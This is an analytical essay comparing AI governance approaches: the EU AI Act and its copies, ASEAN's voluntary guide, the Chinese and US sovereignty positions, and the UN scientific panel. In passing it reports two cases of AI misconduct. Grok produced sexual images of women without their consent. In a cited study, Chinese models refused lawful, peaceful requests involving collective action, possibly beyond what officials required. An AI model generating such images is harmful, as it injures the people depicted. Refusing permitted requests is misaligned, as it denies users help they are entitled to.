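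Suppose an American company sells software that sorts job applications in Europe and Latin America. Following the EU's rules in Latin America too would cost it 2 million euros a year, while maintaining a separate version there would cost 3 million. The company will use the European version in both places, and applicants in Peru will get the EU's protections even though Peru's legislature never adopted them. If a separate version costs only 1 million, the company will sell that version in Latin America, and applicants there won't get those protections.

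AI meets this last condition only in part. A developer trains a large model once, so if it tests the model or documents the training data for the EU, people elsewhere benefit at little extra cost. But an app can label images, switch off a feature or refuse a request in one country but not another. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model because it found EU regulation too unpredictable. Chatham House sees two further limits, weak enforcement and the growing importance of technical standards. China can offer developing countries equipment, software and standards as one package, which the EU cannot.

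A government that copies an EU law saves drafting work and may help its exporters. Copying the GDPR could also make data transfers easier, because companies may send Europeans' data without further safeguards to a country that the European Commission finds protects personal data adequately. The AI Act offers much less. Companies from a country with a similar law still face the EU's own checks, and the country would have to negotiate a separate agreement before the EU accepted its testing bodies. Governments therefore have less reason to follow the AI Act closely than they had to follow the GDPR.

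### The AI Act and its changing dates

The AI Act sorts AI by risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, are legal, but developers must document the system, manage its risks and provide for human oversight. A lower tier mainly requires openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into the lowest tier and faces no new duties. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of large general-purpose models have separate duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models. The law applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market.

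Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 and most other rules since August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but legislators postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also added a ninth ban, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, which applies from December 2026. Indonesia had blocked Grok over such images in January 2026.

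The delay happened partly because companies had no technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the requested standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the law as too demanding on high-risk systems and the amendment as "more cosmetic than real", because it mostly buys time. When governments considered copying the law in 2024, nobody had yet applied its most demanding part.

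### What Korea, Vietnam and Brazil took over

The three countries all grade AI by risk, as the EU does, but differ in what they attach to the grades.

| | South Korea: AI Basic Act | Vietnam: Law on Artificial Intelligence | Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | stricter duties in listed areas such as hiring, loans and health care; labels for AI-generated content; a local representative for large foreign companies | risk tiers (high, medium, low); checks on high-risk systems before use; labels | banned uses; a list of high-risk uses; impact assessments; fines linked to turnover |
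| **Dropped or softened** | all bans; large fines (the maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000) | the separate tier for unacceptable risk, replaced by a list of prohibited acts; fixed fines, left to the government | the EU's product-safety checks before sale; the highest fines (2% of turnover in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per breach) |
| **Added** | state support for the AI industry, such as data centres and research | a national AI fund and shared computing infrastructure; Vietnamese cultural values among the guiding principles | payment to authors and artists whose work trains commercial AI; a ban on autonomous weapons |
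| **Status** | in force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year | in force since March 2026; older systems have until March or September 2027 to comply | approved by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the Chamber of Deputies |

South Korea kept the EU's idea that some uses of AI need more care, but with much weaker penalties. Its fine of $20,000 is too small to change what a large company does. Korea classes police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations as "high-impact", whereas the EU bans its real-time use in public places, with some exceptions. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while Korea's safety duties for advanced models start at 10²⁶, ten times as many.

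Korea's rules for high-impact AI nevertheless took effect nearly two years before the EU's rules for high-risk AI will. Six months later, the Korean newspaper Edaily (2026) reported that industry still worried about how to tell whether a system was high-impact. An amendment that took effect that July directed public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy and provided support for people who have difficulty using AI. Kim Dong-won (2026) of ZDNet Korea reported that in November a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, complained that the Act did not make clear who owes which duties and offered too little to victims of accidents caused by AI systems acting by themselves. Kim also reported that the government's AI strategy committee decided the same month to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones; the exception is defence and security, which the Act does not cover and which will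 get their own law.

Korea's suspension of fines ends in January 2027. Kim Si-so (2026) reported in the Electronic Times that employers have asked for more time because the detailed criteria remain unsettled, and that small companies and start-ups also feel unprepared. Amazon's cloud business, by contrast, praised Korea's choice to favour guidance over punishment in the first year as an example for other countries, according to Shim Jae-min (2026) of Newspim. It sells AI services across borders, so it benefits from light penalties and from similar rules in different countries.

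Vietnam's law mentions culture most directly. It requires AI to conform to Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural values, and to respect national security and the public interest. The law doesn't specify who decides what those values are, and in a one-party state that will usually be the government. The wording could protect minority customs from a foreign chatbot that mocks them, or help officials suppress a chatbot that criticises the party. Vietnam borrowed the EU's tiers, which were designed to protect individual rights, but not the independent courts and regulators that would apply them in Europe.

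Brazil's bill is the closest of the three to the EU's law and in places goes further. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human review. The bill's rule on paying authors and artists addresses a dispute that the AI Act mostly leaves to copyright law. Korea's departures from the EU model favour industry, Vietnam's favour the state, and Brazil's favour authors and the people whom AI systems judge.

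### Why ASEAN chose a voluntary guide

In 2023 EU officials visited a dozen Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to win support for the EU's approach to regulating AI, according to DW's *AI regulations*. Among other things, they wanted companies to disclose AI-generated content and their use of copyrighted material. In October that year Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* described a confidential draft of ASEAN's guide. ASEAN had sent the draft to technology companies, including Meta, Google and IBM, for comment. IBM's regional head of government affairs was pleased that it resembled the United States' voluntary framework. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries thought the EU was regulating before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits.

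A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU did not seek "full harmonisation" and was mindful of cultural differences, but considered similar principles important. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the guide in Singapore in February 2024.

The region's diversity is a good reason for caution about common rules. It has almost 700 million people and more than a thousand ethnic groups, and its governments differ greatly over censorship and hate speech. But ASEAN cannot make laws and all its policies are voluntary, so the guide's voluntary form is weak evidence about what South-East Asians value. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, endorsed the guide and passed a binding law on AI less than two years later.

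### What the guide asks of companies

The guide (published by ASEAN (2024)) rests on seven principles, from transparency and fairness to security and human accountability. It addresses organisations that design or use conventional, non-military AI. Suppose a bank in Manila wants software to judge loan applications. Following the guide, it would take roughly these steps:

1. The bank defines what the software is for and checks this against its own values and those of the society it operates in.
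2. It estimates how likely the software is to harm people, how badly, how many and whether the harm can be undone.
3. It decides how much control to give to staff. For a high risk, the software should only recommend and a person should decide. For a lower one, staff may merely supervise, or the software may run alone.
4. It checks that its data represent the applicants, tests the results for bias before and after launch, and tells applicants that it uses AI.

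ASEAN also warns about staff who get so used to approving the software's recommendations that they miss its mistakes. This is sensible advice, and a careful bank would do much the same under the AI Act. But under the EU law, loan decisions about individuals are high-risk because legislators put them on a list. In Manila the bank rates its software's risk itself, nobody has to check the rating, and the guide sets no penalty for getting it wrong. The guide also has no list of banned uses like the EU's.

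Cultural difference comes in at the second step. When companies assess risks, they should consider "the unique local norms and values in different countries", since some products or topics may be acceptable in one country and not in another. They should also allow for differences in digital development. A developer that offers the same chatbot in Thailand and the Philippines might have it suggest different recipes and recognise different religious holidays in each country, which harms nobody. The developer might also stop the Thai version from discussing the monarchy, because Thai law forbids criticism of it. Some Thais revere the king and would welcome that restriction, but others have gone to prison for saying what the chatbot would refuse to say. The passage gives the company no way to tell a shared norm from a government's demand, and it has no equivalent of UNESCO's condition that respect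 for diversity be consistent with human rights law.

Much of the guide came from elsewhere. According to Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*, it shares its core components with Singapore's 2020 framework. Its drafters also consulted UNESCO's Recommendation and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which are voluntary too. ASEAN thus followed the EU's principles but declined to adopt a similar law, which is close to what the Commission's spokesperson had asked for.

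### What has become of the guide

The guide covered conventional AI, which sorts and predicts, and its drafters recommended a later version for generative AI. ASEAN published one in January 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). It covers new or heightened risks and has a chapter on safety research. It also mentions the risks of the most advanced systems as something to consider later. Ministers also welcomed a proposal for a working group on AI governance.

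There is little evidence of how companies have used the guide. It includes six examples, including the Indonesian transport and delivery company Gojek, the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz and the accounting firm EY. The other three come from Singapore, two of them from its government. All six organisations had their procedures in place before ministers endorsed the guide, so they show that its advice is workable but not that it changed what anyone did. ASEAN's business bulletin (2024) reported that six members had national AI policies in July 2024. Singapore alone had issued 25 governance initiatives, which suggests that the guide spread Singapore's approach to neighbours with less capacity.

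The Grok affair tested both the EU's binding law and ASEAN's voluntary guide. The guide had named deepfakes as a risk, and ASEAN had extended it to generative AI a year before the chatbot began undressing women in photographs. Neither the guide nor its extension gave the three governments that blocked Grok any power over xAI. The EU's law did not ban such images at the time, but it does now. South-East Asian women still depend on national law and on whether their governments choose to act.

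### The Cambridge study

Defenders of regional approaches argue that such comparisons judge other countries by how European their rules look. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a University of Cambridge report, make the fullest case. They collected 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024:

- 72 from APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies
- 85 from ASEAN
- 99 from the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states
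- 71 from the G20

A language model helped label the themes in each document, and the researchers checked quotations and grouped the themes by hand. They then drew a network, counting a theme as a forum's own if it came up at least eight times.

All four forums shared ten themes, including education, work, gender equality, climate and international cooperation. Turobov and colleagues conclude that the forums agree on which problems to solve but differ in the tools they use. They call this functional equivalence, the same idea that lets parties to the Council of Europe's treaty rely on their existing laws. To prevent biased AI, for example, APEC recommends trials supervised by a regulator, ASEAN recommends safeguards when companies deploy a system, the AU wants to close the social gaps that feed the bias, and the G20 asks for more varied training data. Governments should therefore ask whether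 a partner's law achieves the same protection as their own, rather than whether it resembles it.

The AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council endorsed in Ghana in July 2024, shows what a region can add when it starts from its own problems. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the strategy distinguishes four kinds of risk. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that use scarce water. System-level risks, which the AI Act mainly addresses, include bias and breaches of privacy. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. Risks to African values include the loss of Indigenous knowledge and cultural identity. The strategy draws on Ubuntu, a southern African idea that people become fully human through their relations with others.

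Many of these harms fall into the gap that Kriebitz and colleagues found in most AI rules, because no single system causes them. Africa's history of pollution from mining and oil is a good reason to list the environment separately. The AU's idea of African values is also hard to use as an excuse for repression, since the AU counts misinformation and attacks on human rights and democracy among the threats to those values. But the strategy is not binding, though it is meant to prepare the way for a binding agreement, and Turobov and colleagues acknowledge that the AU lacks the capacity to fully carry out its ambitions.

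### Whether different rules achieve the same result

The study shows that the four forums discuss similar subjects, but it does not show that their rules have similar effects. Some of the shared themes, such as "transformative AI" and "AI strategy and policy", would appear in almost any collection of documents about AI. The threshold of eight mentions is also low for a collection of 70 to 100 documents. Gender equality came up 13 times in ASEAN's 85 documents. AI ethics, the theme closest to the AI Act's concerns, reached the threshold in only three of the forums.

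The four forums also share members, so some of the agreement Turobov and colleagues found among them comes from the same governments repeating their positions. Seven ASEAN members belong to APEC, and one of them, Indonesia, is also in the G20. The United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20, and the EU belongs to the G20, although Turobov and colleagues present the four forums as a largely non-Western alternative to the rivalry among these three powers.

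The evidence on effects still consists of official wording. Turobov and colleagues write that ASEAN "mandates" fairness safeguards, but the sentence they quote from the guide uses "should", and the guide is voluntary. On transparency, they treat ASEAN's advice to tell people when AI is in use as equivalent to the AU's call for AI "aligned with the culture and aspirations of the African people". But a lending program could suit local culture and still reject a farmer who never learns that AI was involved.

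Researchers could test the claim of functional equivalence. They could send matched loan applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, to banks in a country with a binding law and in one with a voluntary guide. They could compare how often women were refused, how many learned that software had been used to assess them, and how many got a mistake corrected. If the figures were close, the difference in law would matter little. The Cambridge report has no figures of this kind. Mutual recognition of COVID certificates worked in the EU because any scanner could check any country's signature. Nobody yet has a comparable way to check whether a voluntary guide prevents bias as well as the threat of a fine does.

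Turobov and colleagues answer the objection about enforcement by arguing that building capacity is itself a form of enforcement. Like UNESCO's defence of its assessments, this argument is convincing where countries lack trained staff, and the EU's missing standards show that rich countries can lack capacity too. It is much weaker for companies, because a training course does not give a bank with a large legal department a reason to act when it finds bias in its profitable software.

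They also deny that flexible rules start a race to the bottom, arguing that the forums compete for investment by offering skilled workers and good governance. Their evidence is the forums' own commitments to responsible AI, but a government could make such commitments and still treat companies leniently. South Korea's low fines and ASEAN's voluntary guide are consistent with such a race but do not prove one, since the countries may have judged that heavier rules would do their citizens more harm than good.

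### Imposition or choice

Critics of the Brussels effect see the spread of EU rules as a kind of regulatory imperialism. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* collects arguments that EU laws assume European social norms, economies and regulators, and that most countries had no part in writing them. A law modelled on the AI Act might require inspectors that a poor country lacks and miss that country's own problems. For example, about 117 million South-East Asians work in very small businesses, more than in formal companies, so rules that operate through employers and legal departments would miss most of them.

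The record mostly supports the usual reply that governments choose what to copy. Korea left out the bans, Brazil added payments to authors, and ASEAN rejected the law altogether after a lobbying campaign, with no sign that the EU punished it. Nigeria's House of Representatives has considered a bill with risk assessments and penalties but without the EU's risk tiers. If the EU is trying to use the AI Act to control how other governments regulate AI, it has had little success.

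The reply is less convincing where the EU controls access to its market or to personal data. A start-up in Nairobi that wants European customers must follow the AI Act, although the Kenyan parliament has no say in that law. The EU has even more leverage where personal data is concerned. Turobov and colleagues count only 16 adequacy decisions in seven years and complain that the EU asks whether another country's law is identical to its own. The EU's highest court rejected that reading in 2015, when it held that protection must be "essentially equivalent", not identical. That is already a test of functional equivalence, but the EU sets the test, decides which countries pass and can withdraw its approval.

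When companies apply EU rules worldwide, people in other countries, like the job applicants in Peru, also have no say. But those applicants would have had no more say if the company had kept its American version. Most countries use AI built abroad, on terms set by a foreign company, and European rules may be better or worse than those terms. Their own legislators can still set different rules if they have the market or the regulators to make foreign companies comply. Brazil has more than 200 million people and an established data protection authority, so it can expect companies to adapt to its rules. A country of two million without an established regulator will probably get whatever version is cheapest for the company, unless it acts together with its neighbours.

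## National sovereignty as the principle: the positions of China and the United States

Smaller countries that buy AI from abroad get most of it from the United States or China, and both governments defend each nation's right to make its own choices about AI. China's leaders argue that every state has a right to its own political system and to a share of the technology. The Trump administration argues that international bodies would hold back innovation and bring in values that Americans reject. Each government also wants other countries to choose its own companies' products.

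### Equal rights for states

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on anyone who supplies AI abroad to respect the receiving country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It holds that every country should be equally free to build and use AI, whatever its size, power or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that keep others from developing AI, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. It also supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. China thus accepts global governance, provided that states take part as equals and none has to change its political system.

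The ministry listed democracy and freedom among humanity's common values and asked developers to protect privacy and avoid discrimination, but the text does not contain the words "human rights". UNESCO's members made respect for diversity conditional on human rights law, while China asks for "full respect" for differences in policies and practices without that condition. A government that jailed people for what they typed into a chatbot would be acting against the Vienna Declaration, but under the Chinese initiative it could call this a difference in policy.

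National sovereignty has more to offer countries that buy AI. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance*, issued at a 2024 conference, encourages countries to write AI laws that suit their own conditions. It also asks suppliers to follow local law and respect the religious traditions of the countries they sell to. A company that did this would have obeyed Indonesian law on sexual images before Indonesia blocked its chatbot.

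In Geneva in July 2026, China's ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products independently, without being coerced into taking sides, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This definition covers a government's choice of supplier, but not who controls the data afterwards, or whether a people within the state, such as the Māori, has any say. It also suits China commercially, because much of the pressure to avoid Chinese technology comes from Washington.

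### Core socialist values in a chatbot

Users in China have less choice. Under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve values the Communist Party introduced in 2012 that include harmony, patriotism, democracy and freedom. The measures are more specific about what is illegal, prohibiting content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Other provisions, on discrimination, copyright, personal data and accuracy, resemble European rules.

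In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In one test, described in a 2024 technical standard, the company puts large sets of questions to its model, which must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. After launch, the company must remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. Researchers and firms that do not offer their systems to the public are exempt.

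*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models refused requests with a high potential for collective action much more often than requests that only expressed a political position, even when the proposed activity was lawful, peaceful and in support of the government. The models also refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little to do with mobilising anyone, although the three models that completed a classification task in Chinese correctly labelled such requests as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time.

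A cultural attachment to loyalty or order does not readily explain refusals to help with a rally in favour of the government. The results fit better with a state that fears people organising outside its control, and the 2023 measures impose extra duties on services with a "capacity for social mobilization". Some refusals may come from nervous companies that go further than officials would require.

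### Similar words in Beijing and Brussels

Defenders of China's rules can still argue that the country's ethical tradition differs from Europe's. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared eight principles from a Chinese government committee with seven requirements from the EU's expert group on AI. Both lists include fairness, privacy and safety, and both texts promote transparency, but the two groups meant different things by these words.

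| | Chinese principles | EU requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairness** | upgrade all industries, narrow the gaps between regions, prevent data monopolies | protect people from discrimination by gender, ethnicity or disability |
| **Strength of the duty** | remove prejudice "as much as possible" | AI "must be fair" |
| **Transparency** | improve it continuously | required, so that people can contest decisions |
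| **Privacy** | protection from companies and criminals | protection from companies and the state |
| **The individual** | a responsible member of a community | a holder of rights |

Fung and Etienne trace the Chinese principles to Confucian thought, in which a wise and virtuous government rules for the people and individuals owe the community self-discipline. They trace the European principles to the Enlightenment and to the experience of totalitarianism, which made Europeans distrust the state. The Chinese committee therefore described a direction for AI development, while the European group set limits on AI. On privacy, Fung and Etienne write that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's full access to personal data, and they compare the state to parents who look at their children's information to guide them.

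Their own paper contains some of the best evidence against such a neat explanation. In 1919 the May Fourth Movement rejected Confucius in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy", and China's leaders later brought back the ideal of a harmonious society. Japan has a similar Confucian heritage, but the Japanese trust their government less than Germans trust theirs. People with much the same heritage can also want protection from the state. In 2022 Taiwan's constitutional court ruled that people must have a way to object when the authorities reuse their health insurance records for other purposes.

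The contrast between guidance and prohibition is also outdated. It was based on two voluntary texts from 2019, and China has since written detailed rules on what chatbots must not produce. A later comparison, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), puts more weight on politics. It finds that in China collective welfare and state security take precedence over individual liberties, and that ethical guidelines serve national development goals.

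Fung and Etienne conclude that the two sets of principles complement each other and that countries should adopt both, through international standards. This could work for fairness, because a bank can check its lending software for both bias against women and neglect of poor provinces. It could not work for privacy, because officials either need permission to read someone's messages or they don't.

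### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an institution around its principles. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced it would join, as Stan (2026) noted in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Cao Jiayue and Sun Nan (2026) of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The standing committee of China's legislature (2026) approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. The foreign ministry says it is still working to get the organisation running.

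*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, describes how WAICO will work. A council of members will make decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. Any state may join. The organisation will train people and share technology with developing countries, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. Its founding agreement includes respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity".

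SESEC listed 37 members in the summer, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. No EU or G7 member had joined, and neither had India. A Chinese estimate says the members have nearly half the world's population, but their populations add up to about 40%, much of it in China. Thirteen members are African, whereas no African government helped to draft the Council of Europe's treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference that followed that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

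SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. So far membership has not bound any country to Chinese law. Its members include Vietnam and Brazil, whose legislators have borrowed from the EU's AI Act, and Georgia, which signed the Council of Europe's treaty before joining. But standards can also spread without a vote. If a ministry in Laos trains its staff in Shanghai and buys the software they learned to use, it adopts Chinese technical choices.

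The conference ran from 17 to 20 July, with delegates from more than 100 countries and international organisations. On the opening day, China published the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026), which no delegation had to sign because it was the chair's. It calls for action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI so that the Global South can benefit equally. Its opening points are mainly industrial policy, favouring innovation led by companies, AI in every sector, open-source communities, and data that remain "manageable, controllable and traceable". Few governments would object to most of these points, which are not binding.

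### American objections and American exports

The Trump administration rejects a central institution for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI, and called instead for the independence and sovereignty of nations. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had complained that international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation, that Chinese companies had tried to use them to shape standards for facial recognition, and that vague codes of conduct carried "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". The last complaint appeals to cultural difference, much as Asian governments did when they objected to Western human rights policy in the 1990s.

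The administration prefers to spread American technology. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme in which groups of companies propose complete export packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the government helps with diplomacy and finance. The plan's reasoning was that countries that could not get American AI would turn to America's rivals. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios said that real AI sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. He was there to promote American exports, so his definition, like Jia's, is commercially convenient.

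The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compares the two countries' action plans and finds that they differ in how they see AI as well as in policy. China treats AI as infrastructure under state direction and uses the word "sovereignty" for state control. The United States treats it as an economic engine and a pillar of national security, and relies on private enterprise and alliances among democracies. The United States has been less respectful of other countries' rules, although its approach sounds more liberal. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies. China's initiative at least calls on suppliers to obey local law, though other governments have had little chance to test whether Chinese companies will do so when it costs them money.

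### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that let it restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare, an American legal publication, later said that this and similar interventions amounted to a licensing system in practice, although the administration had said it would not require licences.

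Other governments could reasonably see this as an argument for sovereignty. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi had built its record-keeping on one of the two models. Its contract would have been with Anthropic, but an official in Washington could have ended the service, and neither the hospital nor the Kenyan government would have had a say. The effect on the hospital would have been much the same whether or not the official had good reasons. A government that planned to run its tax office or hospitals on AI had to consider what would happen if the service stopped, and after June it knew that this could happen within a day, even without a quarrel with the United States.

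Switching to another American model would leave the hospital exposed to the same power. An open model, which users download and run on their own computers, would be safer, since nobody can withdraw a copy already in Nairobi. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and whoever downloads one also gets the refusals its developer trained into it. Kenya could retrain the model to remove them if it had the engineers and computing power. A country that wanted to depend on nobody would also need its own chips, and very few could manage that. For most countries, sovereignty in practice means having several suppliers and being able to switch between them.

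The episode also supports the criticism of export controls by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), who argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that such controls have not kept AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Their report came from the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, and contributors included people from Alibaba and Tencent, so its opposition to the controls is unsurprising. However, they cite an article from Brookings, an American think tank, for the claim that controls can backfire. Customers who fear losing access have an obvious reason to look elsewhere, but no one has yet measured how many did so after June.

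The signing of the Shanghai agreement by 29 countries two weeks after the models returned is not evidence of such a shift. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and governments do not usually decide to join a new treaty in two weeks.

### Whether either government speaks for its culture

Defenders of China's position can cite survey evidence. Fung and Etienne point to a 2018 poll in which about 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, and to research that finds high satisfaction with the government. They add that most Chinese people see facial recognition as a benefit to public safety. Much of this opinion is probably sincere, since the state presided over forty years of rapid growth. But people may also be careful about what they tell a pollster in a country that punishes dissent. The government's rules to stop chatbots from helping citizens organise also suggest it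 is not certain that they share its values.

Surveillance is common outside China too. A study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which Fung and Etienne also cite, found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. The two kinds of government differ more in whether citizens can take the police to court than in whether the police have cameras.

The American government has a better claim to speak for its people because they elect it and can replace it. Yet the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's treaty in September 2024, and by September 2025 its successor was rejecting international control of AI altogether, though American culture had not changed in between. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws that the administration had supported, so even senators from the president's own party doubted that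 light regulation was an American value. Although the administration defends the right of nations to differ, it is less willing to give American states that freedom. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Both governments also try to influence the values of AI systems at home, but by different means. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity programmes as an example of the ideology he objected to. A company that ignores the order loses government contracts but can still sell to everyone else and can sue, whereas one that ignores the Chinese measures can lose its right to operate. Critics of the American order reasonably ask who decides what counts as neutral. The same question arises about socialist values in China, but Americans can argue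 about the answer in public and use a different model in the meantime.

Both governments' positions have a serious defence that does not depend on culture. Only states can enforce most AI rules, and whichever power had the most influence over a world authority might capture it. American officials fear that this would be China, and Chinese officials fear that it would be the United States. These fears are a reason to limit what such an authority could do, but they do little to help people whose own government is the threat.

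### What the two still discuss

The rivalry has not ended all agreement. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on helping countries build AI capacity. Each power backed the other's resolution, though the United States did so before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

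Official talks on AI itself have been limited. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* expected political and institutional constraints to keep them that way, and saw more promise in unofficial meetings between experts. In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic. Fudan is a Chinese state university with an interest in presenting the visit as a success.

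Their domestic policies are also more alike than their speeches suggest. The American legal website Just Security compared the two countries' July 2025 action plans and found them converging on three core aspects of AI policy. Both governments encourage companies to release open models, for example. Engineers from both countries also sit on the committees that write international AI standards, where they can agree on a test method without making political concessions.

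None of these agreements requires either government to change what it does at home. Each would have kept humans in control of its nuclear weapons anyway, and helping poor countries use AI wins customers for both. A shared limit on how powerful AI systems may become would be much harder to agree on, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. That would probably mean letting foreign inspectors into data centres in Virginia and Guizhou, and a government that rejects outside control of its AI has the same reason to refuse inspectors.

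## The United Nations dialogue on AI governance

The United States and China both still belong to the United Nations (UN), where all 193 member states now have a yearly meeting on AI. In September 2024 the General Assembly, in which each member has one vote, adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus on 26 August, created both.

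The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy, and present the result at the dialogue. The dialogue lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and is open to every state and to companies, researchers and campaigners. Its topics include the cultural and linguistic effects of AI and the interoperability of different countries' rules. Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI.

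### The summits before it

Before the UN dialogue, governments discussed AI mainly at summits where the host chose whom to invite. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models.

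At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, called for open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and neglected national security. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration, and no leading AI power refused. But that declaration relied on voluntary projects and dealt largely with spreading AI's benefits, so the larger number of signatures is weak evidence that governments had moved closer to agreement on AI's dangers.

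### Choosing forty scientists

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the autumn of 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the secretary-general proposed 40 names. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the UN was going far beyond its mandate and criticized the selection as not transparent.

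Eight of the members are nationals of African countries, and all five UN regions have members on the panel. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Nationality is only a rough guide to someone's background. The panel lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, for example, but she teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The field is also small, and the same people recur in it. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Mark Coeckelbergh, who warned against using cultural difference as an excuse, is a panel member.

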